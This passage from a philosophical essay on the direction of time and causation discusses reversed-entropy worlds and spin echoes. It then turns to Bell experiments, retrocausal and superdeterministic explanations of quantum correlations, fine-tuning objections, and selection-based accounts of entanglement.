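Real molecules don't follow such exact paths. *How does the evolution become irreversible?* points out that, because of the uncertainty principle, the classical description is inaccurate after a single collision. An accurate simulation would have to use quantum dynamics throughout, which is extremely difficult for more than a few particles. Quantum dynamics is reversible, so it doesn't rule out a reversed world. But Albert has argued that if quantum measurements involve real random collapses, as some theories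 hold, falling entropy is essentially impossible, because the collapses would soon destroy the coordination it requires.

Physicists can reverse some real processes. In a spin echo, which Erwin Hahn discovered in 1950, atomic nuclei in a magnetic field rotate at slightly different rates, so their combined signal fades. A radio pulse then puts the faster nuclei behind the slower ones, and the signal returns when they catch up.

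Runners on a straight road behave similarly. If three people start together and run at 3, 4 and 5 metres per second for 100 seconds, they reach 300, 400 and 500 metres. If they all turn round and keep the same speeds, they reach the start together 100 seconds later. Stopping one runner on the way back prevents only that runner from arriving on time.

Spin echoes show that how fragile a return to order is depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. In a gas, one misplaced molecule soon disturbs the rest. Nuclei that hardly interact can regain their order even if a few are disturbed, with only a slightly weaker echo. Williams's claim about local interventions is very plausible for ponds, eggs and whole worlds, but it doesn't hold for every process in which order returns. Neither a simulation nor a spin echo tests whether causes could run backwards, because the experimenter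 acts on the system from an ordinary world, where entropy rises, and looks for results afterwards.

### Premises an opponent could deny

Price assumes that a reversed world needs no more fine-tuning than ours, and by one measure this is correct. If each of 100 gas particles in a box is equally likely to be in either half, the chance that all are on the left now equals the chance that all will be there in an hour, so the two sets of microstates are the same size.

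Williams replies that the two histories differ in kind. We can specify "all on the left now" without knowing the forces, but which microstates will lead there in an hour depends on the forces in detail. But they differ in this way because we are describing both by their state now. If we described the second history by its state an hour from now, the description would be "all on the left", which is just as simple. To prefer the earlier description, we have to assume that the initial state is the one that should be free of coordination.

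The window example involves the same choice. Williams keeps everything before the window opens as it was and works out what happens afterwards. An inhabitant of the reversed world would remember the later events, so she would keep those fixed and work out the consequences for what we call earlier times. Entropy rises in that direction, so opening a window would have the same stable effects as it does here. Elga's egg is the corresponding case in our own world. If we make a small change, keep the future fixed and calculate backwards, the egg's past becomes absurd, but we don't conclude that our world has no causes.

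Williams considers it a huge drawback to say that effects come before their causes, since the link between causal order and time order is part of what a theory of causation should explain. This objection is serious for someone who thinks time has a direction apart from entropy, but it has no force against someone who defines the past as the low-entropy end of history.

Even if we calculate in Williams's direction, it is not clear that causal relations disappear. If someone heated a sealed container of gas in the reversed world, then by Williams's own argument the disturbance would return the gas to ordinary behaviour, and its pressure would rise. On Woodward's definition, that seems enough for temperature to be a cause of pressure there, because the intervention needn't actually happen. Williams can reply that the intervention would replace the world we were asking about with a different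 kind of world. But any intervention that didn't happen would have changed history if it had happened. This seems to me the weakest step in the argument.

This reply awkwardly implies that nearly everything near the pond would count as a cause of the stone's leaping out, since almost any earlier disturbance there would have stopped it. We couldn't use such relations to bring about a particular result, as we can with the link between smoking and cancer.

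An opponent could also deny that causes have to make a difference. The philosopher Alyssa Ney identifies causation in physics with determination by the laws. This determination would still hold in the reversed world, but with no basic distinction between cause and effect. Williams objects that such theories don't explain why we can use statistical patterns to work out which variable is the cause.

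### Are our concepts reliable there?

Williams suggests that our causal concepts may not be reliable in reversed worlds, as in the world of p-ons, because these worlds are so far from the conditions in which the concepts developed. Williams prefers this to the stronger claim that reversed worlds contain no causes. In *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward make the same point about philosophers' imagined worlds in general.

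Woodward agrees that either there are no causal relations in such a world or we don't know what to say about it. He compares the case to arguments about personal identity that involve transplanting minds into new bodies. We developed our idea of a person in a world where this doesn't happen, so it may not settle such cases.

He also doubts that a world of falling entropy could contain agents, since agents must be able to manipulate their surroundings fairly reliably. Someone in our world who tried to uncook an egg would have the same difficulty, because their hands could control only its large-scale features, and nearly all the microstates with those features would leave it cooked. But in her own order of events, an inhabitant of the reversed world cracks and cooks eggs as we do, so she wouldn't be trying to uncook them.

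If Williams and Woodward are right, Price can't treat a causal verdict about the reversed world as decisive. Price could reply that the argument needs only a fact about how creatures in other circumstances would apply causal concepts, not a verdict of our own. *Pragmatist Realism about Causation* (DeWitt 2026) argues that Price's positive case rests on an unacceptable premise, and that we can identify causes through human concerns and practices while treating the causal relation as objective.

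Imagining a whole world in reverse can't settle this dispute, because the accounts disagree about whether "earlier" means anything apart from entropy and independence. If it doesn't, the reversed world is just our world described backwards, and its causes run in the same direction as ours. If it does, the reversed world is a different world, but its inhabitants couldn't tell the difference.

A reversed region inside our universe would be a better test because we could compare it with our surroundings. Nobody has observed one, and it would be hard for one to last near us. Light from our side would disturb the region, as the open window did, because it would arrive without the coordination that falling entropy requires.

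## Could an intervention affect the past in quantum experiments?

Nobody has found a region where entropy falls, but physicists can produce strange correlations in an ordinary laboratory. A few philosophers and physicists think the best explanation is that people's choices affect the past.

### The Bell experiment

A source sends one particle of a pair to Alice and the other to Bob. Each chooses one of two settings for a measuring device, 0 or 1, and gets one of two results, up or down. They are so far apart that even a signal travelling at the speed of light could not carry one person's setting to the other in time to affect the result. A trial counts as a success if the results match, unless both settings are 1, when the results must differ.

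Suppose each particle leaves the source with a fixed result for each setting. To succeed whenever at least one setting is 0, Alice's result for setting 0 must match both of Bob's results, and Bob's result for setting 0 must match both of hers. All four results are then the same, so the trial fails when both settings are 1. Fixed instructions can therefore succeed for at most three of the four pairs of settings, or 75 percent of the time if the pairs are equally common. Varying the instructions from trial to trial, or letting the particles respond at random, only mixes fixed instructions, so it can't raise the average above 75 percent.

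Physicists usually report the outcome as a CHSH value, named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. It is four times the difference between the success rate and the failure rate, averaged over the four pairs of settings. A success rate of 75 percent gives 4 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 2, the highest value that a common cause in the past can explain. Wood and Spekkens (2012) explain in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations* that quantum mechanics predicts a success rate of about 85.4 percent for suitable measurements. That gives 4 × (0.854 − 0.146), or about 2.83 (exactly 2√2).

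In 2015, physicists in Delft tested this with electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart and measured a CHSH value of 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. The diamonds were too far apart for a signal at the speed of light to pass between them during a trial, and every trial gave a result, so lost particles couldn't have biased the sample. They ran only 245 trials, so the evidence against the limit of 2 was modest, but other groups soon closed the same loopholes with far more data.

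### A correlation that no past cause screens off

Let a and b be the settings, A and B the results, and λ everything in the particles' shared past that affects the results. If common causes screen off the correlations they produce, then

P(A, B | a, b, λ) = P(A | a, λ) × P(B | b, λ)

Physicists call this condition *factorizability*. If it holds and λ is independent of the settings, the CHSH value can't exceed 2. Experiments have produced values above 2, so no common cause that is independent of the settings screens off the correlation. The quantum state of the pair doesn't screen it off either, because the experimenters prepare the same state every time and the results are still correlated.

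One alternative is a direct influence between Alice's side and Bob's, as in the de Broglie–Bohm theory, where particles always have definite positions. This influence has to travel faster than light, which fits badly with relativity because observers moving at different speeds would disagree about which measurement came first.

Interventions don't reveal any direct influence between the results. If Alice forces her particle to point up instead of measuring it, Bob's results don't change. How often their results match does depend on her setting. When Bob's setting is 1, they match 85 percent of the time if she chooses 0 and 15 percent if she chooses 1. But Alice and Bob can discover this only by comparing their records later. Bob's results are up half the time whatever she chooses, so she can't use her setting to send him a message.

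### How the future could come in

John Bell, who derived the first limit of this kind in 1964, assumed that the settings are free variables and that λ doesn't depend on them. *Lapsing Quickly into Fatalism* (Norsen and Price 2021) is a debate between a physicist and a philosopher about two ways of dropping that assumption.

On one, called *superdeterminism*, something in the past influences both the settings and the particles. Norsen compares this to a drug trial in which the coin happened to give the dummy pill to all the patients who were going to die anyway. Price agrees that if we took such hidden coordination seriously, we couldn't learn anything from randomised experiments.

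Price favours the other way, *retrocausality*, on which the settings influence the earlier state of the particles. A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose Alice measures spin along one of two perpendicular axes, and Bob's axes are at 45 degrees to hers, except for one combination at 135 degrees. Suppose also that her choice affects the pair as it leaves the source, so that both spins point up along her axis or both point down, with equal probability. By the ordinary quantum rule, Bob's result then matches hers with probability cos²(22.5°), or 85 percent, when the axes are 45 degrees apart, and 15 percent when they are 135 degrees apart. These are the rates that quantum mechanics predicts.

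In this model, the state of the pair is a common cause that screens off the two results from each other, and nothing travels faster than light. The influence runs back in time from Alice to the source, then forward to Bob. The physicist Olivier Costa de Beauregard published this zigzag idea in 1953, before Bell's theorem. The model is only an illustration, because it gives Alice's setting a special role that a serious theory would also have to give to Bob's. Price accepted in 2021 that nobody yet had a complete fundamental theory of this kind.

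Bell was not persuaded, and when Price sent him papers on backward causation in 1988, he replied, "When I try to think of it I lapse quickly into fatalism." Price thinks this worry applies to superdeterminism, which makes the measurement settings effects of the past, but not to retrocausality, which leaves the experimenter's choice free.

### What an interventionist would have to show

Woodward's four conditions don't exclude this kind of influence. If a coin sets Alice's axis and has no other connection with the pair, tossing it is an intervention on the axis. Her axis then affects the earlier state if the probabilities of that state would differ between heads and tails. Only the added condition that interventions don't affect the past would rule this out.

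However, nobody can compare the earlier states, because measuring the pair on its way to Alice would disturb it and so change the experiment. If she could learn the state without disturbing it, she could also choose the axis that the state had seemed to rule out, which would produce the contradiction in the bilking argument. Dummett's reply to that argument protects retrocausality because nobody can find out the state before choosing, but the same limit prevents anyone from checking that the influence exists.

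Woodward allows us to use a well-supported theory to work out what would happen under an intervention that nobody can perform, as with the Moon's effect on the tides. In these quantum experiments, however, theories with different accounts of the hidden influence predict the same results. Wood and Spekkens point out that some causal graphs can represent either retrocausal or faster-than-light influence, depending only on where we place a hidden variable in space and time. They call its location "mere window-dressing". An interventionist can therefore make sense of the claim that Alice affects the past, but has no experiment that would establish it.

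Price argues indirectly from symmetry in time. A photon enters a polarising device through one of two channels and later leaves a second device through one of two channels. Alice sets the angle of the first device, but someone else chooses the input channel at random, so she can't send a message. Her angle still determines the photon's polarisation between the devices, apart from a possible shift of 90 degrees. If the underlying physics is the same in both directions of time, the angle that Bob chooses for the second device should also affect the photon before it arrives. Norsen objects that this argument relies on the textbook idea that measurement forces a single outcome. It fails for the de Broglie–Bohm and many-worlds theories, which both have time-symmetric laws.

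### Which accounts of time leave room for it

Norsen and Price discuss three explanations of why causes precede their effects, which Price lists as definition, thermodynamics and the standpoint of agents. Price argues that none of them justifies treating Bell's assumption as a basic principle of physics.

- If causes come first by definition, we couldn't call Alice's choice a cause of the earlier state, but the state could still depend on her choice.
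- If the direction comes from the low-entropy past, an influence on the hidden state of the particles is not clearly excluded, because that state has left no record in the present macrostate.
- If the direction comes from the standpoint of agents, Alice has no reason to treat the hidden state as fixed, because she couldn't find it out before choosing.

Maudlin's view that the laws produce later states from earlier ones would rule out retrocausality. Norsen is open to a basic direction of this kind. A confirmed case of retrocausality would be strong evidence against Maudlin's view.

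It would also be a problem for the accounts that rely on independence. Norsen imagines a source whose sequence of particles depends on when a windstorm cut the power, and measurement settings that depend on the number of blueberries in an assistant's pancake. If the settings are correlated with the particles, details of the storm must be correlated with details of the pancake, although neither affected the other. Price answers that this needs no conspiracy, because if we connected a television's remote control to the blueberry count, the blueberries would control the television too.

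Norsen accepts that the correlations would then have an explanation, but points out that they would still exist and would stretch back to the early universe. This second point matters more for the direction of causation, because Papineau's theory and the statistical-mechanical accounts both assume that influences are unrelated until they meet. Retrocausality would make that assumption false for some microscopic details, so defenders of retrocausality need to explain why the assumption still works so well for coins and coffee.

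### The fine-tuning objection

In the zigzag model, the spins point up or down along Alice's axis with exactly equal probability. If they pointed up 60 percent of the time, Bob would get "up" on one of his axes 57 percent of the time when Alice chose one setting and 43 percent when she chose the other. She could then send him messages faster than light. The model matches the experiments only because the exactly equal probabilities make how often Bob gets "up" the same whichever setting Alice chooses.

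Wood and Spekkens prove that this problem is general. They start with three facts about Bell experiments: the two settings are independent of each other, and neither person's results depend on the other's setting. They then assume Faithfulness, which rules out influences that happen to cancel. So there is no causal link between the two settings, or between either person's setting and the other's result. Neither result can affect the other, because one person's setting would then be correlated with the other's result. The only possibility left is a hidden common cause of the results, unrelated to the settings, and such a cause can't produce a CHSH value above 2.

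Every causal explanation within this framework therefore needs fine-tuning, whether it involves faster-than-light influences, superdeterminism or retrocausality. The proof doesn't cover models with causal loops. *Classical causal models for Bell and Kochen-Specker inequality violations require fine-tuning* (2017) extends the result to experiments where the measurements needn't be far apart, so the problem isn't limited to influences across a distance.

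A natural reply is that something may guarantee the balance. *Are Retrocausal Accounts of Entanglement Unnaturally Fine-Tuned?* (Almada, Ch'ng and Kintner, 2015) traces the fine-tuning in an explicit retrocausal model to a basic symmetry. In the zigzag model, for example, a symmetry between up and down would make the two equally likely, with no need to adjust the numbers. *Quantum causal models, faithfulness and retrocausality* (2015) uses Näger's idea that some fine-tuning can be stable, and concludes that unfaithfulness constrains retrocausal explanations without necessarily ruling them out.

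Antony Valentini offers a different reply on behalf of the de Broglie–Bohm theory. He thinks the balance is a kind of equilibrium that particles reached over time, like the even spread of a gas. If so, any particles that haven't quite reached it could carry signals faster than light, so his version might be testable.

Interventionists don't need Faithfulness to define causation, since they can separate cancelling routes, like those of the contraceptive pill, by holding one of them fixed. But nobody can hold the particles' hidden state fixed, so the analogy allows for retrocausality without being evidence for it. If a retrocausal influence must be perfectly hidden, there should be a good explanation for that, and a symmetry would be a much better one than coincidence.

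Another option is to change the rule about common causes. *Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical theories (2021)* notes that many researchers prefer *quantum causal models*, which can explain Bell correlations without fine-tuning. These models give up the ordinary form of Reichenbach's Principle by letting a quantum system act as a common cause even if it doesn't screen off the results in the classical way. Alice's setting then affects only her own side, and no influence has to travel into the past.

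### Selection instead of causation

A college that admits students for high marks or athletic ability creates a correlation between the two traits among its students. In *Taming Entanglement*, Price and Wharton (2025) propose that preparing a pair of particles has a similar effect. Suppose a source can produce pairs that always give matching results when Alice and Bob make the same measurement, or pairs that always give opposite results. If it produces both kinds equally often, the results match half the time and are uncorrelated. The correlation appears when the experimenter restricts the source to one kind. Bell correlations work the same way, with four kinds of pair.

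Selection clearly plays this role in *entanglement swapping*, which the Delft group used. In the ideal version, two sources each produce an entangled pair of particles. One particle from each pair goes to a joint measurement in the middle, and Alice and Bob each measure one of the other two. The middle measurement has four equally likely results. Alice's and Bob's results are uncorrelated overall, but when they sort the trials by the middle result, each group of trials shows Bell correlations. If the middle measurement happens last, standard quantum mechanics lets us treat its result as a collider that both sides influence.

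Price and Wharton argue that the correlations in an ordinary Bell experiment look causal because the selection comes before the measurements. Suppose a student got into the college for athletic ability alone. Without that ability, she would have been rejected, and her marks would have been no higher. But if something had guaranteed her admission in advance, she would have needed high marks instead. The experimenter's control over the initial state guarantees the selection in the same way, so we can say that if Alice's result had been different, Bob's would have been too.

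*Retrieving the Baby* (Price 2026) claims that the proposal requires neither influences faster than light nor a correlation between λ and the settings. Factorizability fails because selection can correlate variables that don't influence each other. The proposal assumes that the four kinds of pair would be equally likely if nobody controlled the source. Price defends this assumption by symmetry with the middle measurement in entanglement swapping, whose four results are equally likely. On this view, we control the beginnings of experiments and not their ends because the universe began with low entropy. The proposal therefore fits best with the entropy account of time's direction.

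Price (2026), in *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias*, acknowledges taking for granted the larger pattern that links both results to the initial state. This is a serious gap. Price illustrates selection with a character, Charlie, who collects random results from Alice and Bob and discards trials until the rest match the quantum predictions. Charlie can do this because he sees their settings and results first, but in an ordinary Bell experiment the preparation is over before Alice and Bob choose their settings. If the preparation depends on those later choices, as Charlie's selection does, that is retrocausality. If it doesn't, "selection" correctly describes the statistics but doesn't explain why fixing an earlier state creates the correlations. Price allows for both readings by calling the initial state a "Correlator", a variable that creates correlations when held fixed, whether or not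 it is an effect of the other variables.

### A model that runs equally well backwards

In classical data, a collider can reveal causal direction without an experiment, as blood pressure does for weight and anxiety. Pienaar (*A time-reversible quantum causal model*, 2019) asks whether passive observation can do the same for quantum systems. Observing a quantum system usually disturbs it, so Pienaar counts an observation as passive if the observer makes the same measurements in every run and chooses nothing.

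The result covers *unbiased* processes, in which a completely random input state produces a completely random output state. Their causal graphs must also have *layers*, so that any influence from an early layer to a late one passes through those in between. For a particular kind of minimal measurement, the statistics of such a process also fit a process with every arrow reversed, so observation alone can't reveal the direction.

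The conditions matter because not every device has a valid reverse. A device that discards whatever Alice sends and always gives Bob the same state is biased and has no valid reverse, because the reversed device would have to force Bob to send that state, whatever he tried to send.

Pienaar suggests that the direction of causation may come from the observer who intervenes, which would support causal perspectivalism. The result is compatible with that view but doesn't establish it. The reversed equations for weight, anxiety and blood pressure also fitted the data but gave the wrong results for an intervention. The model also contains no intervention that changes an earlier result. A perspectivalist still has to explain why all observers have the same orientation in time, so that both Alice's and Bob's interventions affect what comes later.
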